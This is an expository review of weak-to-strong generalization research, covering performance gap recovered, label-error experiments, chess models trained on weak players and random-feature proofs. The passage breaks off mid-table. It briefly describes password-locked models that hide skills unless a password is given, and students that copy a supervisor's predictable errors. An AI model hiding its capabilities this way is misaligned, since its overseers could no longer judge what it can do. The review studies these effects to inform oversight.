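# Weak-to-strong generalization when the student lacks the skill

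## What it means for a skill to be absent

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels to become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were interested in how humans supervise models. Developers shape language models partly by having people rate the models' outputs, which works only while the raters can tell good output from bad. Once a model writes code that no rater can follow, the humans become the weaker party. To study that situation in advance, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

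The usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization is that the strong model had already learned the skill in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large amount of text or images, and that the weak labels only elicited it. This leaves open what happens when the model did not learn the skill in pretraining. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as not having learned it.

### The experiment

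The procedure needs a task whose correct answers the experimenters know. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets on topics including science, sentiment and ethics. They turned each item into a question with two possible answers, balanced so that guessing scores 50%, and split each dataset in half.

1. They trained a small pretrained model on the first half, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
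2. They had the supervisor label the second half. Because it had not trained on those items, it made its ordinary share of mistakes on them.
3. They trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the second half with the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task with good supervision.

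They scored all three models against correct answers on separate test items, and summed up the result in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 10 of them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would score 0, a student as good as the ceiling model would score 1, and a student worse than its supervisor would score below 0.

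When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were more mixed on chess puzzles and poor on the preference data behind ChatGPT. The basic effect on language tasks does not depend on OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI, which works on openly available models, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure; on four others, every model was already nearly perfect.

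PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but it leaves out how well the student did before it saw any labels, which matters for judging whether the student lacked the skill. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports this starting accuracy for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same tasks. The students started at 75.1% on average, so they were already far from ignorant of the tasks. Their supervisors scored 4.1 points higher than that, and training on the supervisors' labels raised the students 7.4 points above their starting accuracy. With a ceiling 11.2 points above the start, PGR on these averages is about 0.46.

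The strong ceiling is not a strict upper limit either. On test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of that is probably noise, since two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline items. But if any of the effect is real, weak labels can teach a student a little that it didn't know, as well as elicit what it already knew.

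### Why the student was expected to win

It is not obvious why a student would ever outperform its supervisor, since training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, errors included. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels faithfully would copy every error. Burns and colleagues argued that there is reason to hope for better, because a model that can generate complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also argues that strong pretrained models do not need to learn new tasks from scratch, because training only has to elicit their latent knowledge.

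EleutherAI restates this argument in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules produced the labels. The student can do better than the supervisor only if its prior, a preference held before seeing any data, favours the truth strongly enough to outweigh that evidence. The argument could fail if a student with no relevant knowledge can still do better than its supervisor, in which case the preference for the truth would have to come from somewhere other than pretraining. One candidate is the student's inductive bias, meaning the solutions that a model and its training method favour before any labels arrive.

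### Four cases

Papers on the subject speak of latent, unseen and new capabilities without always keeping them apart. At least four situations hide behind these words.

In the most familiar case, the student's pretraining data included examples of the task. SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that the GPT-4 models' pretraining text contained similar questions in some form.

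A student may also represent the target concept, the rule that gives the correct labels, without ever having seen the task. A network that has processed millions of photographs without captions or categories may well place spaniels near other spaniels and away from terriers. Training on labels then only has to attach names to groups the network already represents. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the student outperformed its supervisor there too.

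A student may also represent a concept that is not salient, meaning that the concept is hard to read out of the model or is not what the model uses by default to answer the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and assembled pairs of poems in which the better one always contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Any large language model can detect the word, but nothing in the task suggests that it determines the answer, and their method, which uses no outside labels, did no better than guessing. The model needs labels in such a case, and even poor ones might help.

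Finally, the student may not represent the concept in any usable form. For example, a network trained only on photographs of animals might then be trained to judge whether Finnish sentences are grammatical from images of the printed text, using labels from a beginner who is right 70% of the time. The network may have learned to detect edges and shapes, which will help it tell letters apart, but the animal photographs contain no information about Finnish grammar.

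Only the Finnish example involves a skill that is absent in the strict sense. In each of the other examples, the student already has the target concept, and the labels select or name it.

The line between having a skill and lacking it is blurry. Salience comes in degrees, and training on weak labels can raise it. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an answer off a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. When they finetuned the student on weak labels before fitting the probe, it reached 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the true answer easier to read out. A student can also represent part of what it needs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student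 whose pretraining has narrowed the target concept to a small region of the space of possibilities without fixing the direction within it. This student does learn something from its supervisor, but only after pretraining has ruled out most of the possibilities.

Most published tests involve latent skills rather than absent ones. The 22 language datasets are popular public benchmarks, and EleutherAI's replication reused them. Some of the theory also focuses on latent skills. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization is possible by eliciting latent knowledge from a pretrained model.

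The question also makes sense only if the student could learn the absent skill from correct labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting in which a student that starts from random weights fails even on correct labels, given the amount of data allowed. The student's ceiling, meaning its performance when trained on correct labels, is below the supervisor's performance. A student's failure in such a setting therefore can't be attributed specifically to weak labels.

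### Pretraining leakage and low scores

Burns and colleagues identified pretraining leakage as the main threat to their results. Pretraining data contains human-level performance on many of the tasks that researchers later use as tests, for example in forum answers or slightly reworded versions of the task. A student that has been trained on thousands of correct answers to science questions is easy to steer back towards correct answers. The data would have no such examples of skills beyond the human level, so a model might acquire those skills only indirectly, which could make them harder to elicit. They accept that leakage may make their results too optimistic. Consistent with this concern, they found that prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as finetuning on many tasks, which indicates that much of the relevant knowledge was already easy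 to elicit.

A student can score at chance on a task and still have the skill, so testing the student first and keeping the tasks on which it scores at chance does not ensure that the skill is absent. Wen and colleagues found that pretrained models often scored near 50% on three standard benchmarks, no better than random guessing, even with a carefully tuned prompt. They then searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others, subject to simple logical constraints, such as that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right. Finetuned on these labels, with no correct answers from outside, the models matched models trained on correct labels on two of the benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on checking solutions to mathematics problems, which shows that they already had the skill.

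Researchers can deliberately make a model appear to lack a skill it has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the skills back without the password. High scores after training are also ambiguous. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a gain does not by itself show whether training created a new capability or made an existing one easier to reach.

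A better test looks at how much the student had to be told. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. They run through the training examples in order and record, before each update, the model's loss on the next label, which is the number of bits it would take to send that label to someone holding a copy of the model. From the total over n examples they subtract n times the finished model's average loss on fresh items:

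EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (final test loss)

The excess description length estimates how much generalizable information training put into the model. Suppose a student has a loss of 1 bit on each of its first three labels and 0.1 bits on every later label, with a final test loss of 0.1 bits. It has absorbed 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 bits. A student whose loss falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 bits over 10,000 examples ends at the same loss but absorbs about 4,500 bits.

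The first student behaves as if it already had a few candidate rules and only needed to learn which one applied. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of language model, reports that drawing out a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes no more than a single example provides. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, and so few parameters can hold little of a new skill. Fast learning is therefore good evidence that a skill was latent, but slow learning is weaker evidence that it was absent. The measure depends on the training method as well as the model, and a concept that the model represents in a tangled form might also take many examples to extract.

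### What the evidence can establish

The outcome depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as on what the student knows. Independent errors are those the student cannot predict from the input, as when a supervisor mislabels one item in five at random. With enough data they tend to cancel out, and the student can come close to the target concept. Systematic errors follow a rule that the student could learn, as when a supervisor marks every long answer as correct. With more data, the student learns the faulty rule more thoroughly.

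Proofs can establish whether a gain is possible without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) compares a narrow supervisor with a wider student, both networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. It proves that, for one family of target functions, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so a tenfold cut in the supervisor's error cuts the student's about a hundredfold. One such result is enough to refute the claim that pretraining is always necessary. Theorems about random features cannot establish how often real tasks resemble the target functions in the proof.

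Experiments with artificial label errors can isolate causes. If the experimenter changes the pattern of the errors but not their number, any change in the student's accuracy must come from the pattern. But when the student is a pretrained language model, the experiment still concerns a latent skill rather than an absent one.

Studies that vary pretraining come closest to addressing the question for language models. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) from the Pythia and OLMo model families, and found that the student begins to beat its supervisor only after a fairly sharp transition. This is good evidence that the gain depends on pretraining, but much weaker evidence about which part of pretraining matters, because a later checkpoint has improved in many ways at once, including general reading ability. Removing one concept from the pretraining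 data and leaving the rest unchanged would separate the effect of that concept from the effect of general competence.

Testing the student on items too hard for the supervisor can show how far its gains extend, though the student may also have seen hard items in pretraining. Failures are the hardest to interpret, because a PGR near 0 on preference data could equally mean that the student lacks the concept, that the concept is not salient, or that the student has learned the supervisor's systematic errors. Only a separate measurement of what the student represents could distinguish these explanations.

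## Controlled experiments on the weak source's errors

### How errors cancel

In the simplest case, a student can beat its supervisor without any prior knowledge of the task. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, is right 70% of the time, and makes each mistake independently of the others. If it labels the same question eleven times, the majority is right whenever at least six of the labels are:

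P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

The majority answer is correct 78% of the time with three labels and more than 99.9% of the time with 101. A student that gave the majority answer after eleven labels would be 22 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, without having learned what makes an answer correct.

Now suppose that 30% of the questions are long, and that the supervisor gets every long question wrong and every short question right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but all eleven labels for a long question now give the same wrong answer, so the majority is always wrong.

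Most training sets contain each question only once, so the student pools labels across questions that it treats as alike. A classifier with few adjustable weights has to give similar answers to similar inputs, so the correct labels on neighbouring items outweigh a wrong label on one of them. A student that memorized each item separately would reproduce every mistake. The student therefore doesn't need to have the target concept in advance for errors to cancel, but it does need an inductive bias that groups items with the same correct answer. Pretraining can supply good features for that grouping.

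### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error in an appendix. They ran SciQ's science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and used its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question, as features. The student and supervisor were both linear classifiers, but the student used all of the features and the supervisor used only the first k. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 items and had them label another 13,000 for the students.

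The students improved very little on their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors on test items much more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that the students had copied mistakes. If a supervisor is 70% accurate, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly 70% of the items. If the two agree on 85%, they must make the same mistake on at least 15% of the items.

Burns and colleagues then started with correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor restricted to the first 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, reaching roughly the accuracy of the supervisor's labels before the flips.

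For linear students there is an exact rule. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a student that can represent some functions of the input and not others, and that fits the supervisor's labels as closely as those functions allow. If e is the supervisor's error, Pe the part of it that the student can represent and Qe the part that it can't, then

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain over the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − A

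where the error is the mean squared error and A is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student inherits the mistakes that it is able to express and drops the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Such figures arise if, for instance, A is 2 and the supervisor's error has one part of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that cannot represent the larger part ends with 2 + 1 = 3 and beats its supervisor. If it can represent the larger part but not the smaller, it ends with 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse.

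These formulas don't require the student to have learned the target concept beforehand, only that the concept lie mostly within the range of functions the student can represent, so that A is small. Li and Cai also prove that one cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether the student has improved. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but training on the same supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other. This is a problem when the student lacks the skill, since the developers may have few correct labels to check against.

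Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels for each of several language datasets, all with the same number of errors. One set came from an ordinary weak model. They made the others by flipping correct labels:

- on randomly chosen items;
- on the longest items;
- on the shortest items;
- on the items where the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- on the items where the ceiling model was most confidently right.

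PGR varied widely between the sets, and so did the course of training. With a weak model's labels, students often improved at first and later began to fit the supervisor's errors, so stopping early can preserve some of the gain. When the errors fell on the longest items, students learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the good results with random noise, because human mistakes are very unlikely to resemble it.

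The most extreme test made the weak model's errors trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating the answer in the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with a margin of error of 0.108. The student's pretraining and the accuracy of the labels were the same as before. A student can therefore have a latent skill and still gain almost nothing, because copying the supervisor is easier than using the skill.

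The results on today's models may not fully carry over to future ones. In the main experiments, the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. But a future model with extensive knowledge of human behaviour could be much better at predicting what a human rater would say, including when the rater is wrong. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. It means that pretraining can hurt as well as help. A student that lacks the target concept but has an accurate representation of its supervisor's judgement would be in an especially bad position, because the only salient explanation of the labels would be that they follow the supervisor's judgement.

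A similar pattern appears when nobody has deliberately corrupted the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students gained more when their mistakes before training overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35, still statistically significant, after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. The paper also compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. If that trend continues, there will be less room for this kind of gain when supervisor and student are both language models.

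All of these students had pretrained features, so their skills may have been latent rather than absent. Testing whether errors also cancel without pretraining requires students that start from random weights.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained such students on chess. They use the word "transcendence" for a model that outperforms every source of its training data. Their students were transformers with 50 million parameters, and the training data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model was trained on games as plain text to predict the next character, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. These models learned only from the games, whereas the GPT-4-family students that Burns and colleagues tested on chess puzzles had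 been through general pretraining.

To limit the quality of the supervision, the researchers trained three models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, on the Glicko-2 scale, where an average player is rated around 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

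The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both were clearly better than any player they had learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 also reached about 1500, so it did not surpass the players it had learned from.

These ratings depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. At temperature 1, it picks each move with its assigned probability. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the likeliest move. The two successful models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures.

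A short proof explains why. Suppose k players face the same positions, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). With unlimited data, a model trained to predict the moves ends up with the average of the players' probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

If R is the average reward for playing in a certain way, the model's reward at temperature 1 is the average of the players' rewards:

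R(f) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the best player's reward

An average cannot exceed its largest value, so pure imitation never beats the best player in this setting. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the model beats the best player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

The vote can work even if most players don't know the best move. Suppose there are ten players and 20 legal moves, and in each position one player knows the best move and the other nine pick at random. The best move gets a probability of 10% from the player who knows it and 4.5% from the others' random choices, or 14.5% in total. Each of the other moves gets 4.5%. At temperature 1 the model plays the best move about one time in seven, but near temperature 0 it plays that move every time. This also works with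 a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, because the best move is still the most frequent one.

Real games fit the assumptions less neatly because most positions after about the first 15 moves are unique in the data, so the network usually has only one player's choice to copy. It has to pool what players did in similar positions. When the researchers mapped its internal activations, positions clustered partly by which side was winning, although they had never given it that information. The weak players' games alone seem to have been enough for the network to learn features that make this pooling possible.

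Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a small number of positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. One would expect this pattern if weak players often play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments. A move that loses one player's queen will usually not be the most common choice in similar positions.

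Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They found that the variety of moves players chose in common positions fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. If so, the stronger players would share their remaining errors.

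That account fits the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared only three datasets, which differ in skill as well as diversity, and they could measure diversity only in positions that occur often, mainly in the opening and the endgame. All three models also ended at roughly the same rating, which would also happen if a network of this size could not learn to play above about 1500 from text alone. Training the same network on much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

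An older family of chess models with a different architecture shows the same effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained only on games by human players at a different level. Each network plays above the level of its training data. Anderson and colleagues compare the weakest network to a committee of players rated 1100, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post on the chess transformers, put this network's rating at about 1500, though it learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200.

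Maia also makes many human-like blunders. When a human makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position in the paper, the versions trained on weaker players all predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, and the prediction changes only at a rating of around 1500. A majority vote among players can correct mistakes that few of them make, but not mistakes that most of them make.

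These experiments partly answer the question about absent skills. The networks started with no knowledge of chess and learned it from weak players, and the successful ones became better than any of those players. In individual positions, however, the better move was usually one that many of the players would have found, and the models found such moves more consistently. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors, and say it offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions that human experts could not devise.

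### Whether training itself favours correct answers

In the chess proof, the whole gain comes from how the model selects its moves. But the proof assumes that the model reproduces the players' probabilities exactly. A real network has limited capacity and training, and some errors may be harder for it to fit than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training alone shifts probability towards correct answers.

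He trained transformers from random weights on mathematics problems in four areas, including equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the main dataset, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the incorrect solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The source was therefore right exactly half the time, and the student had no pretraining to help it distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

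Measuring the result takes some care. Suppose a model merely copies the frequencies in the data, and that a problem has ten equally common wrong answers. The model gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer beats any one of the wrong answers in a direct comparison. A low-temperature model would exploit this, but it doesn't mean that training has favoured the truth. Krestnikov instead compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could produce:

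share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. The largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59.0% with random errors. With a single false rule it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the correct and incorrect solutions had the same length. In direct comparisons against one wrong solution, the same model preferred the correct one 87.4% of the time with random errors, so the usual way of measuring the effect greatly exaggerates it.

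Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this dataset. On a second dataset, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. Some of the difference is an artefact, because small models assign probability to solutions that never occurred in training. The preference was also fairly robust to more random error. When each correct solution came with four random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 36.1%, compared with the 20% share that copying frequencies would give. With a single false rule, the model's preference depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

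Another of Krestnikov's experiments separates errors that follow a rule from errors that the student can predict. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and he varied only the way in which the dataset picked one of them. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the dataset picked the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
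| By a formula involving all the numbers in the problem, which the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers, which is hard to learn | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number, which is easy to learn | 43.4% |

The formula involving all the numbers is systematic, but the model treated the resulting errors much like random ones because it could not learn the formula. Whether an error is independent or systematic therefore depends on the student. A more capable student might learn the formula and then lose its advantage, a concern Burns and colleagues also raised about models that are good at predicting human mistakes.

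The low score in the bottom row may mean that the model moved towards the false answers, or only that it became less sure of the correct one, and the saved data cannot be used to tell which. Even there, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the specific wrong answer that the dataset would have used. In a separate experiment, one false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution did worse than the correct solution, which scored 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models favour correct answers more strongly when the false rule takes longer to describe.

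These students learned mathematics they lacked from the data alone, though their source was wrong half the time. But the source also demonstrated the correct method on every problem, and the students had to separate that method from noise. They did so with only modest success, and when the errors followed a consistent false method, they usually could not separate the two methods at all.

### Sources that know different things

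Errors may also fail to cancel because most people share them, while a few specialists know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a student can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers built an artificial world to test each one.

The experiment's world is a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as where a character died or who heads a country's government. The researchers took the structure of a real graph and had a language model replace all the names with invented ones, which gave them about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They then simulated experts, gave each one its own copy of the graph with some facts wrong, and had each write short paragraphs about the entities. A student trained on these paragraphs had to complete statements about the true graph.

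Unlike the chess models, these students were pretrained. They were GPT-2 and, for the hardest task, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Their pretraining data could not have included the facts about invented places, so those facts were absent in the strict sense. But the students could already process English and may have had some ability to combine facts.

**Skill denoising** works the same way as in chess. Every expert knows the same fraction of the graph, and each has different random errors. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the student reached over 80% accuracy at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 scatter their answers over many names, so the correct answer is the most common even without a majority. With few experts, too few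 give the correct answer for it to stand out, and with only one, the student would learn that expert's errors as facts.

For each fact, some of the experts knew the correct answer, but no expert knew close to 80% of the facts. The student learned facts it had lacked and ended up knowing more of them than any single expert, but each one came from an expert who already knew it.

**Skill selection** drops the assumption that everyone writes about everything equally often. A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each averages 50% over both fields. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a student that simply imitates the text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so it beats both of them even at temperature 1. The chess proof ruled this out only under the assumption that every player was equally likely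 to be the source of a move in any position.

Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for two experts, a and b. If r is an expert's reward on input x, and g is the probability that the text about x comes from that expert, the student can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

The advantage requires that, on average, the expert who knows more about a topic also writes more about it. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often about both fields, the second factor would be zero and the advantage would disappear.

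The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in them. A parameter α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a fraction s of an area wrote down each fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). Suppose an expert has s = 0.9 in one area and s = 0.01 in another. At α = 1, the expert writes down about 90% of the facts in the first area and 1% of those in the second. At α = 0.8, these shares rise to 92% and about 21%, so the expert writes roughly twenty times as much about the second area as at α = 1, and nearly all of it is wrong.

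Accuracy rose with α. With enough experts, it became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph. Abreu and colleagues present this as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. However, the simulation seems to draw each expert's wrong facts separately, so ordinary cancellation of errors probably contributed to the result. If all the non-experts had repeated the same false answer, the specialists could have outvoted them only by writing more about the topic than all the non-experts combined. Here too, the student learned only facts that at least one expert knew.

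**Skill generalization** is the case closest to one where no source has the skill. The researchers gave each expert a single area of knowledge, this time without errors, and asked the student questions that needed facts from two areas. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that the head of government of Galadron Abyss is Morrathis Voidstrider. Neither can name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. To show the student what such questions look like, the researchers included in the training data up to 80,000 two-step facts where a single expert knew both halves.

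With all 80,000 examples, the Llama student correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed two experts' areas. Always naming the most common answer of the right type for the second step gets 20%. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the student's accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. The student answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so it knew the necessary facts in most of the cases where it failed to combine them.

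Accuracy rose above 60% when the researchers trained the student to write down the intermediate answer first, in this case Galadron Abyss. They note that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because at least one expert could then answer each step.

They also offer an argument for why a student would learn to combine facts at all. It could memorize the two-step examples in one large table, or it could store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. A learner that prefers the more compact solution will combine facts once

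number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + fixed cost of combining

With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, the condition holds unless the fixed overhead exceeds the equivalent of 25,500 table entries. Yet the student failed on about two thirds of the questions that crossed areas. Either training favours compact solutions less strongly than assumed, or looking up two facts in turn without writing down the first requires a large overhead in a transformer. This matters when the student lacks the skill, because the argument then depends on the student's inductive bias in place of pretraining, and here that bias provided only part of the benefit.

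No expert could have answered the questions that crossed areas, so in that narrow sense the student gained an ability that none of its sources had. The training data had demonstrated the necessary procedure tens of thousands of times, and the student applied it to facts that the experts had stated correctly. Abreu and colleagues also mention skill discovery, which their framework does not cover. Skill discovery would presumably include a student working out a method that no source had demonstrated.

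## Proofs of improvement without pretraining

The chess networks could pool the moves of many players. A single trained network is harder to improve on because it gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the same input, so a majority vote over its labels would change nothing. Several proofs show that a student can still beat such a supervisor without pretraining, and they specify what must replace pretraining.

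### Random feature networks

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, work with about the simplest network that has a meaningful notion of size. It has two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by a list of random weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The random weights never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, which set how much each unit contributes to the answer:

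f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M·x)

Here x is the input, the u's are the random weights, the w's are the output weights and M is the width (the number of units). A wider network has more random features to combine and can approximate more functions, so strength means width.

The supervisor trains on unlimited correctly labelled data, so its only errors come from having too few units. The student is far wider (infinitely wide in most of the proofs), starts with all its output weights at zero, and trains only on the supervisor's outputs. Error is measured as mean squared error, scaled so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

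An infinitely wide student can represent everything the supervisor can, including its mistakes. The linear students of Li and Cai, by contrast, improved on their supervisor only because they couldn't express some of its errors. Medvedev and colleagues object that when a theory restricts the student in that way, it isn't clear whether the student is stronger than its supervisor or just different. Their student can copy the supervisor perfectly, and does if it trains long enough, so the gain depends on stopping training earlier.

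### Why stopping early helps

Let e be the supervisor's error. One can treat functions as arrows, where the squared length of an arrow is the average squared value of the function. The target then has length 1. Because the supervisor is the best fit available with its features, the part of the target that it misses is at right angles to its own function. Pythagoras's theorem gives that function a squared length of 1 − e, and the same right angle makes its component along the target 1 − e as well. So

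supervisor = (1 − e) × target + orthogonal error

squared size of the orthogonal error = (1 − e) − (1 − e)² = e(1 − e)

The supervisor's error, e, has two parts. The supervisor understates the target by a fraction e, which contributes e², and it adds a component orthogonal to the target, which contributes e(1 − e). When e is small, nearly all of the error comes from the orthogonal component, and a student that left it out would have an error of e². With e = 0.04, the understatement contributes 0.0016 and the orthogonal component 0.0384, so the student's error could fall from 0.04 to 0.0016.

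Nothing in the labels marks which part is which. But gradient descent, the standard training method, learns some components of a function faster than others. A student that starts from zero and learns a component at rate r has acquired a fraction 1 − exp(−rt) of it by time t. Suppose it learns the target direction at rate 1 and the directions containing the orthogonal error at rate 0.01. Its error at time t is

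[1 − 0.96 × (1 − exp(−t))]² + 0.0384 × (1 − exp(−0.01t))²

| Training time | Error along the target | Error copied from the supervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1546 | less than 0.0001 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0153 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0384 | 0.040 |

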